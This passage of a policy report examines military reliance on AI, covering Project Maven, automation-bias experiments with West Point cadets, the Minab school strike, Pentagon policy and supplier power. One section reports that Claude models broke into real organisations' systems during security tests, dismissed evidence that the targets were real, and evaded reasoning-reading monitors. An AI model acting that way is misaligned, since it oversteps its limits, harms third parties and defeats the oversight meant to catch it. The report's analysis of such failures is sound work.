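2. Ten real rounds followed, with ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden.
3. After answering, the participant usually received a recommendation, which the researchers presented as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
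4. The participant could then keep the answer or change it.

The researchers varied at random whether the recommendation was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. They interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. Participants who had got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right.

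Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, because the AI's advice was often correct. The 16% figure is less certain than the others because very few participants scored near the top of the scale for AI background. The accuracy results give some further support. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the advice better, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

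In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. Their main results come from the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the answer against a guide.

| Result | Cadets | Public | Rounds counted |
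|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | All easy rounds with AI advice (516 and 1,592) |
| Did not switch after right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% | All easy rounds with AI advice (516 and 1,592) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% | Only easy rounds with wrong AI advice (870 in total) |

The figures of 3.9% and 8.3% both describe how often the cadets followed wrong advice. They did so 20 times in 516 rounds, or 3.9%, but that total includes rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled them. If about half the advice was wrong, as the random design implies, the cadets made 20 errors in roughly 258 rounds, or 8%, and the public made 143 in about 796, or 18%. The adjusted figures, including the 8.3%, also allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, and are the better guide to what happens when a system is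 wrong. On either measure, the cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the public.

The 45% figure may overstate distrust of the AI, because the study treats every failure to switch after right advice as aversion. It therefore seems to include people whose first answer was already right, and the cadets had got 77% of their practice rounds right. Counting only the rounds with right advice would roughly double the figure to about 90%, but it would not remove this problem. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, so the result is weak evidence that cadets are as averse to AI as the public.

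The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots spread widely in between. The cadets were volunteers from one course, about 45% of those invited. They also differ from other young people in more than their training. Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's teaching probably helped, but they cannot prove it. Cadets are also not experienced officers, and identifying a drawing of an aircraft is much simpler than judging a target in a war.

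The experiment probably made oversight look easier than it is. Participants formed their own view before they saw the advice, but an analyst using Maven usually sees the yellow box first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and no military would knowingly field such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has just seen 500 good recommendations may therefore be worse prepared than the cadets were to catch a bad one. The experiment also didn't test whether people notice what the machine misses.

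Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the matched public changed theirs about as often either way. The cadets' result is encouraging for designers because reviewers who respond to evidence of testing can adjust how much they trust a system, provided the military tests it properly and reports the results truthfully.

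### Two accidents with opposite causes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe, and partly to the crews' established practice of relying on the automated settings.

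Operators can also reject a system's output when it is correct. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Members of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's data showed it climbing.

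Teaching crews to trust machines more, or less, only replaces one kind of accident with the other. More trust might have saved the airliner but could not have saved the Tornado, and more suspicion might have saved only the Tornado. Crews need a quick way to check whether a particular output is right, such as a second sensor or a radio call to someone who knows which aircraft are in the area. Two accidents can't show which mistake is more common, partly because nobody investigates a correct decision as thoroughly as a disaster.

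### What review missed in Minab

The strike on the girls' school in Minab, on the first day of the war with Iran, passed through a much longer process than a Patriot crew has. By March, a military investigation had reached the preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, according to two officials who spoke to the news site behind The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the mistake down to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Later reports describe several chances to catch it:

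- Years earlier, an analyst had noticed changes at the site and left a note. Investigators found that the military missed the note and that its systems did not exchange information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.
- The Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts telling users to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
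- Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information placed a school at the site, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. It was unclear whether anyone had asked specialists to compare old and new images.

Semafor reports that without that comparison, reviewers who relied on the outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Another reviewer or ten more minutes with the same file would probably have changed nothing, because finding the error required information from outside the file.

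Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If Cohen's sources are right, automation bias is a poor explanation for the strike, because the software gave a correct warning and people set it aside. The crew of the Vincennes did much the same, though here the motive was speed. AI may still have contributed indirectly, because when software can supply new targets within minutes, checking an old one feels like a delay.

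*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places the strike in a longer series of American targeting mistakes. A 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. The military made such mistakes before it had its current AI tools, which supports Crootof's view that the institution is at fault, but AI could still be making them more frequent.

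These accounts of Minab rely largely on anonymous sources. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted an investigation report in April, but members of Congress were still demanding its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Cohen's sources said commanders had not ordered the full intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and needed more time because the failures went back years. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence already shows that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions.

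Delay and secrecy also weaken oversight of later strikes. One of Cohen's sources said CENTCOM had blocked access to the investigation. Only a handful of officers could read the interviews with those involved, although the information might have helped commanders still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes.

Oversight also depends on records of how the military used AI. In February 2024, US Central Command's chief technology officer said that Project Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. But Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, reports that the US military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. Without that information, investigators cannot compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI.

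Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in civilian deaths does not show that Maven was the cause, because a force that strikes more targets will tend to kill more civilians even if its accuracy stays the same. But the lack of evidence is a serious problem for anyone who defends Maven as more precise.

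### When the system misjudges its own situation

A reviewer may have to deal with a system that has misunderstood where it is or what it is doing. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. They tended to disregard or misinterpret considerable evidence that the systems were real.

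In the most serious case, the model repeatedly described the setting as a simulation in its written reasoning. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model largely continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued the task recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

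Anthropic then tested whether automated monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that act in real time reliably blocked the dangerous actions. But a set of monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. People at Anthropic had made a similar error. In July, the company said that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, and in September it admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements.

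The search for further incidents shows how quickly such work exceeds what human reviewers can handle. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of model activity, and a first filter selected 9.2 million for closer review. At three minutes each, one person would need 460,000 hours to read them, or about 230 working years, so Claude reviewed them instead. An earlier automated search of a much smaller set had missed one of the four incidents.

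These tests ran without the usual safeguards, and the models had instructions to attack something, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a targeting system would behave this way. They do show a weakness in a safeguard proposed by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who want the Pentagon to preserve readable records of an AI system's reasoning so that people can audit its output. Such records would help investigators, but a fluent explanation could mislead a hurried reviewer just as one misled the monitor. It is safer to check a recommendation against evidence that the system did not produce, such as a recent photograph.

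### Is human approval a formality?

Some officers in Gaza reported spending about 20 seconds on each name that Lavender produced, which is too little time for approval to be more than a formality. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect human oversight to narrow further as the systems become more capable. Kahn warns that merely placing a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security" and can even add to the load on people under stress.

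Kahn nevertheless thinks oversight can work. Armed forces can decide who uses a system, train those people, test the equipment and write the procedures, which gives them more control over their users than most companies have. Kahn also co-wrote the cadet study, which is the best evidence for this view. The study shows that some people resist bad advice much better than others, but it doesn't show that a few weeks of training would make the others as good at it.

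Careful review would also take fewer people than it might seem. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that people carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage. If there were four stages and each review took ten minutes, 5,000 targets a day would require about 280 reviewers, far fewer than the 2,000 people who staffed the targeting cell in 2003. A force would have enough people to check the results if it kept some of the staff it saved with AI, but not if it cut its headquarters to 20 people.

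Reviewers could also divide their time according to risk. Suppose 4,500 of the 5,000 targets have recent images and no civilians nearby. If the 20 reviewers spent two minutes on each of those, they would have nearly 11 minutes for each of the remaining 500. Two minutes is still very little time to approve an attack, and the method works only if the software identifies the risky cases correctly, as the alerts reportedly did in Minab.

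An alert is a weak safeguard if a commander in a hurry can ignore it. The software could instead withhold a flagged target until a named officer records a new check. This would fit Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal to make one person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. But it would be unpopular at the start of a war, when commanders want targets quickly and the database may be full of old records. Analysts could prevent much of the delay by updating those records in peacetime.

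Another option is to examine a sample thoroughly. The 20 reviewers work a combined 240 hours a day, so they could spend an hour on each of 240 targets chosen at random. If 1% of all targets were wrong, and an hour was enough to recognise a wrong one, they would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one each day. That could reveal a fault in the system within a day or two. But it would not protect people at wrong targets outside the sample, so sampling can only supplement individual review.

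Air and missile defence may leave only seconds to respond, which is too little time for any of these methods. People then exercise most of their control beforehand, by setting where the weapon may fire, at what and for how long. Those settings can be wrong, as the Patriot accidents showed.

For most planned strikes, commanders can choose a pace that leaves time to check targets carefully. Better training for reviewers would not have helped in Minab if senior commanders knowingly bypassed the warnings. If war plans come to assume 5,000 targets a day, officers who slow down to check them will fall short of the plan, so they will be under pressure to approve whatever the system recommends.

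## What do laws and policies require of human control?

Officers who review targets in Maven must obey the laws of war and their commanders' rules of engagement. But the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons does not cover Maven, and Congress has set no minimum time for checking a target. These rules mostly determine who is responsible for an attack, and few affect whether a military could operate without AI.

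### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 policy. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguity from the older version. Allies use similar language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, cites the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

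The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Annett and Giordano (2026) write in *Losing the Loop* that it requires human involvement in all engagements by AI-based systems, but the text contains no such requirement. A commander may exercise judgement before launch by choosing the area, the period and the kind of target. Defense One's report that Pentagon policy requires people to select every target must therefore be based on other rules or on practice. The directive also does not ban any kind of weapon, though Lawfare, a website on national-security law, reports that it is commonly misread as doing so, even inside the department.

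How much scrutiny a weapon gets depends largely on who picks the target. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A Ukrainian drone is therefore semi-autonomous if its pilot marks a truck on the video before the signal fails, but autonomous if its pilot sends it to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley. The hardware and most of the software could be identical in both cases. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions do need an update, because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

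| System | Testing under the directive | Approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected | Yes | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends a base, ship or vehicle by hitting incoming objects | Yes | No |
| Most other autonomous weapons | Yes | Before development and again before fielding |
| Cyber weapon | No | No |
| Decision-support system such as Maven | No | No |

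Three officials must approve a weapon at each stage. They include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. Before a weapon is fielded, they verify that realistic tests have covered possible enemy countermeasures, that trained operators can understand the controls and switch the weapon off, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The deputy defence secretary can waive the officials' reviews when there is an urgent military need.

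Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. Lawfare cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through one, and Lawfare saw no evidence that this had changed. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it leaves out the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations abroad.

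The directive's testing rules require officials to confirm, before a weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This should shorten R, the time needed to restore a capability. But the directive doesn't require a force to keep another way of doing the weapon's job, so a unit could follow every rule, switch off a faulty weapon as its training prescribes, and have nothing to use instead.

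### Why decision-support systems fall outside it

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and Maven does not launch weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think policymakers have neglected software like Maven because they assume it preserves human judgement as long as a person makes the final decision.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out possible targets to an operator or prioritize selected targets, so software that does this as part of a weapon must pass the directive's tests. Because of the exclusion, Maven does not have to pass them, though it does similar work for a whole region.

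Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems, make legal reviews of these systems mandatory, and consider requiring suppliers to declare how interpretable their models are. These changes would make responsibility clearer and improve testing, but they would do less to reduce dependence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list deskilling among the risks, but the training they propose covers how AI systems fail, not how to work without them.

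In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update might radically change the American approach to AI in war. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as central to a debate in Washington about whether the government has adequate safeguards for bombing with AI. By early December no public report showed that the Pentagon had issued a new version, so the 2023 text appears to still be in force.

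### The January strategy and the Barrier Removal Board

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. It calls for the military to have the latest frontier models within 30 days of their public release, and makes meeting that deadline a primary criterion for buying them. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

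Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that models improve too quickly for the armed forces to use versions that are months old. In the memo, he therefore instructs the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning that a model does something its users did not intend. In remarks that Air University published, he said the department now treated barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks".

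Slow approval does have a drawback, because staff keep using worse tools while they wait. But nobody has measured either of the risks that Hegseth compares, and the balance between them surely varies with the task. The same 30-day deadline applies to a new model that summarises supply reports, where poor performance wastes an afternoon, and to one that ranks targets, where it could get people killed.

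On a plain reading, the board could also waive the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, because the directive is department policy rather than a statute. There is no public sign that the board has done so.

Congress could take those rules out of the board's control. A draft of the 2027 defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June, would write the directive's review process and its standard of human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, records of how a system selected its targets, and a central collection of failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from any part in a decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. The committee also urged the department to "maximize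 uses" of these technologies. The office that would judge the tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The manual-control provision comes as close as anything in these American texts to limiting dependence on AI itself, because operators can take over a weapon only if they still know how to run it. It would not help headquarters staff who had forgotten how to build a target list without AI.

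The January strategy makes it easier to change suppliers but could increase dependence on AI itself. It requires modular designs, so that another company can replace one component without the main contractor's help. But it also orders a funding review of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy. A commander who wants to switch off the software for a day to see whether the staff can still plan may first have to defend the exercise's budget.

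### The June memorandum

Trump ordered the update of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It directs agencies to bring in models from several suppliers and to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that personnel depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example where operations require it, so the White House evidently expects some suppliers to be hard to remove at once.

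The memorandum deals more directly with supplier dependence than any other instrument discussed here, but it treats dependence on AI itself as normal. It requires agencies to secure the supply of AI, not to preserve a way of working without it.

Assurance, which means making sure systems are reliable and controllable, is one of the four pillars of the memorandum, NSPM-11, along with adoption, adaptation and accountability. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. The first objection is slightly overstated, because the memorandum gives the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to write a joint assurance strategy and standard test methods. But the work is split among the three officials, and none of them is clearly responsible for it. The objection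 about money is correct, since the planned test range and the research on controllable AI both depend on Congress choosing to fund them.

Kane and Chaudhry also argue that hurried evaluation is counterproductive, because if nobody has identified a model's faults, operators learn not to trust it and work around it in the field. They add that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, so rushing has not reliably sped up the work either.

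Under the accountability pillar, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for protecting civil liberties. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses this language as lip service.

### Rules written into contracts

The directive does not cover decision support, so some of the clearest limits on the language model inside Maven came from its developer, Anthropic. AI companies set usage policies that list what customers may not do with their products. Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits, which led to its removal from the Pentagon and to lawsuits.

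The January strategy was meant to end this practice. It directs the department to use models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications, and to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July.

The objection to limits set by companies is that they let private firms make military policy. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and an army with eight suppliers might have to follow eight sets of rules. The objection is convincing when a company reserves the right to decide case by case, but weaker when the limit is fixed and the buyer knows about it before signing, because the buyer can then go to a competitor.

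Another complaint about the "any lawful use" clause is that procurement is replacing legislation. The clause permits whatever the law does not forbid, and Congress has passed few rules on military AI. Directive 3000.09 is only policy, so a use that violated it might still be lawful. Officials and companies also negotiate these contracts largely in private and can rewrite them at the next renewal. Contracts will likely set more of the rules in future. Crowell & Moring expects the government to turn the four pillars of NSPM-11 into contract requirements.

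Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to set the rules instead. Suppliers would have to document a model's known failures before winning a contract, and a person would have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon used lethal force. Commanders could waive the five seconds, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds is only a quarter of the time some Israeli officers reported spending on each name from Lavender.

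The group argues more convincingly that Congress will find it harder to add rules once a weapon is in service, because units adapt their doctrine to it and the programme gains defenders. If so, dependence results from weak rules and also makes stronger ones less likely.

If an AI company forbids the use of its model for a task, military staff cannot come to rely on the model for that task, so company limits unintentionally reduce dependence. Terms that allow "any lawful use" remove this limit on dependence. They also remove the risk that a supplier will object in the middle of an operation.

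### What the laws of war require of an attacker

The main rules on attacks are in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions called Additional Protocol I. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the core duties as binding custom:

1. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian buildings from military ones.
2. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
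3. They must take feasible precautions, which include verifying the target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be civilian.

These duties apply whatever tools a military uses, so they cover strikes planned with Maven, which the Pentagon directive does not. They fall on the people who plan or decide on an attack and do not require a person to approve each shot. In 2019, states at the UN agreed that the law continues to apply to autonomous weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them (Blanchard, *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*).

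How much verification the law requires depends on what is "feasible", which roughly means practicable in the circumstances. Comparing a target file with a recent photograph is feasible when a staff has days to prepare. A commander with 20 analysts and 5,000 targets a day might say that it is not. The better reading is that it is still feasible, because the commander could attack fewer targets. The law therefore gives armies a good reason to keep people who can verify targets, but it does not require them to do so or set how many analysts they must employ.

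### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers all military AI, including decision support. Endorsing states agree to train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to keep the ability to deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. The declaration is not legally binding, and no inspector checks whether states comply. Its training measures could slow the loss of judgement, but like the Pentagon directive, it does not call for a substitute to take over when a system is deactivated.

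The UN talks cover only autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. On 21 November 2026, the treaty's 128 member states agreed in Geneva to spend up to two years working out new rules. Around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026).

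Press accounts of the result range from Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), and both are partly right. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed for states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, but Russian objections blocked a mandate for such a treaty. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) notes that whether it will be legally binding remains open. States had previously only discussed what rules might contain, and they now have a deadline for writing some.

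Blanchard argued before the conference that governments should stop treating a treaty as the only worthwhile outcome, because non-binding guidance can also change behaviour and prepare the ground for later law. That is plausible, but under consensus, any of the 128 states, including those that build the most advanced weapons, can block guidance as easily as a treaty.

A treaty banning certain autonomous weapons would directly limit dependence on them by keeping armies from having them. The November mandate does not guarantee such a ban, and even if one were adopted, it would not cover Maven.

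### What the United States and China have said

At a meeting in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The agreement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and covers only that decision.

A broader promise is known only from one official's description. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Other accounts were vaguer. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*, the Chinese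 account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

Bessent's version would not limit military dependence on AI, even if both governments adopted it in writing. A military could comply by having an officer spend 20 seconds approving each recommendation, and still be unable to fight without the software.

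## How much power do the builders hold?

Private companies build most of the AI systems that armed forces now use, and they keep power over a system after selling it. Their engineers understand it best, and the companies supply its updates and set its terms of use. A company may also own the platform and the format in which it stores a military's data. It can stop supplying the system, and one of its employees could sabotage it.

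### Knowledge and updates

American forces used Claude to plan the January 2026 raid on Venezuela, but Anthropic's officials learned of this only afterwards. One told Defense One that the company worried most that it had not validated the model for compiling target lists. The Pentagon had little idea where Claude was likely to fail, and Anthropic, which knew more about that, did not know how the Pentagon was using it. A former senior military official said using such tools was becoming "a journey of discovery for the government", and guessed that each company had at most one or two people on site to help users.

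Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a different impression. According to Ma, Michael said Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department and that rivals had been slower to offer forward-deployed engineers, who work alongside the customer. Both accounts could be true if a few engineers served thousands of users.

The builders' knowledge has limits too. An aircraft designer can usually explain why a rib is thick, but nobody can tell from a language model's parameters what errors it is likely to make. An AI company's knowledge comes mostly from test results, training records and experienced staff. A military could acquire some of that knowledge by running its own tests of the model on military tasks.

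The builders' power to supply updates was clearest in 2022, when American staff needed technology companies to retrain Project Maven's models overnight for the war in Ukraine. The military had the images but relied on the companies' staff to do the retraining. A model still runs without updates, so this power matters most against an enemy that quickly changes its camouflage or jamming.

### Google's two contracts

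Google signed a contract in September 2017 to help Project Maven analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter the following April saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and a dozen resigned (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019 (Fortune, *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018).

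The Pentagon therefore had about nine months' notice. Palantir soon took over the work, and Microsoft, Amazon and the computer-vision company Clarifai also joined the project. The Pentagon kept the capability even though the protest changed what Google did.

In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees, and later about a thousand, signed a letter against the deal, but the company told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why the staff had less influence this time. Layoffs had weakened their position. Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven and shares the reporter's surname.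 And because OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted similar terms, the Pentagon would still have had other models if Google had refused.

Google's contract says the company's technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thinks the contract also requires Google to remove technical safeguards that block anything lawful the government wants to do. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract offered a firmer guarantee against some kinds of surveillance, but OpenAI has published less of its contract, and other clauses may weaken the guarantee.

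Power over the terms of use for language models has largely passed from the builders to the Pentagon. It now has several suppliers, and by ordering Claude's removal it has shown that it will punish one that refuses. A researcher at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, pointed out that today's models are too large and slow to run on a drone, but worried that the contract would set a pattern for later models that can run on one, when the terms might be much harder to tighten.

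### Palantir and the Maven platform

Palantir's position is stronger because it owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the US military and its allies. The ceiling on its main Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS. In September 2025 the Marine Corps bought a licence for all marines (U.S. Marine Corps, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2025). In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it an established place in the budget. The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for the 2027 fiscal year.

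Vendor lock-in means a buyer cannot change suppliers without great expense or delay. Suppose a headquarters has kept its target records in one company's platform for ten years. It can export a list of coordinates in an afternoon, but it will have much more trouble moving the links between each launcher, the radio signals heard nearby and the officer who approved the record. Staff will also have built small programs inside the platform that may not run anywhere else.

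If switching suppliers would cost $150 million and the next contract lasts ten years, a rival must charge over $15 million a year less for the switch to save money. The existing supplier can therefore charge nearly $15 million a year more than a rival without losing the customer. In wartime, the bigger problem would be the months in which staff work slowly on an unfamiliar system. Toh and Mullins cite a custom cloud that the US Navy could not move off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it.

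Palantir replies that its software works with any company's AI model, and CSIS describes demonstrations in which Maven takes in object detections from outside software. This makes the tools inside Maven easier to replace, but not Maven itself, since each outside tool that connects to it gives users another reason to stay.

The US Army has gone further towards a single supplier. In July 2025 it merged 75 contracts into one agreement with Palantir, which the U.S. Army (2025) said would lower costs and speed up delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) puts the agreement's value at up to $10 billion over ten years. All 75 contracts already covered Palantir's software, so the merger did not in itself remove any competition. But a unit that already has a licence for Palantir's tools has less reason to try another company's.

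### Starlink over Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is not AI, but it shows what happens when a supplier runs a military system from hour to hour. SpaceX can change Starlink's coverage at any time, whereas Anthropic could not alter or shut down the copy of Claude on the Pentagon's networks.

Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025) cites three people who say that in 2022 Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukrainian troops were trying to retake. If they are right, the owner of a private company decided where an army could use Starlink during an offensive.

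By 2026 Ukraine was also using SpaceX's satellites to steer drones. Kuragina (2026) writes in *Tethered to Starlink* that the link let them hit moving vehicles dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front. On 14 October, Ukrainian commanders reported that drones were losing connection above 160 kilometres per hour, and several operations failed. The limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres per hour the next day, then rose again a day later, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026).

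A speed limit lets the supplier take away one capability and leave another. A fast drone loses its link, while a headquarters stays online because its terminal does not move. The supplier can also tighten or relax the limit from day to day.

Published accounts differ on who was responsible for the Starlink limits. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that SpaceX acted at the request of the White House and gave no warning. Meduza also describes the limits as American pressure in a dispute between Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but says it is unclear how the White House makes these decisions. Tucker and Lawrence (2026), in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, attribute the limits to Musk. The effect on a Ukrainian drone pilot is the same either way, but if the White House asked for the limits, the episode is better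 evidence of American power over Ukraine than of SpaceX's power over governments. Zelensky has said that Ukraine sought American approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

Nobody has published a figure for the capability lost (L), but a drone that needs a live link to follow a moving truck is of little use without that link. Russian forces were attacking throughout, so the time allowed (T) was close to zero. Ukraine was still working on substitutes nearly seven weeks later. Long-range strikes on moving targets therefore probably meet the test for dependence.

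### Parnas and the war that lasts half an hour

Forty years earlier, the computer scientist David Parnas had argued that in some wars the builders could not help at all. In 1985 Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Parnas had worked on software for a Navy fighter-bomber and had no "objections to weapons development in general", according to The New York Times (1985). The case against the SDI's software had three steps:

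1. Nobody could test the software under real conditions, because that would take a full nuclear attack with the enemy's actual missiles and decoys.
2. Large programs contain errors that appear only in real use, so the system would probably fail the first time anyone needed it.
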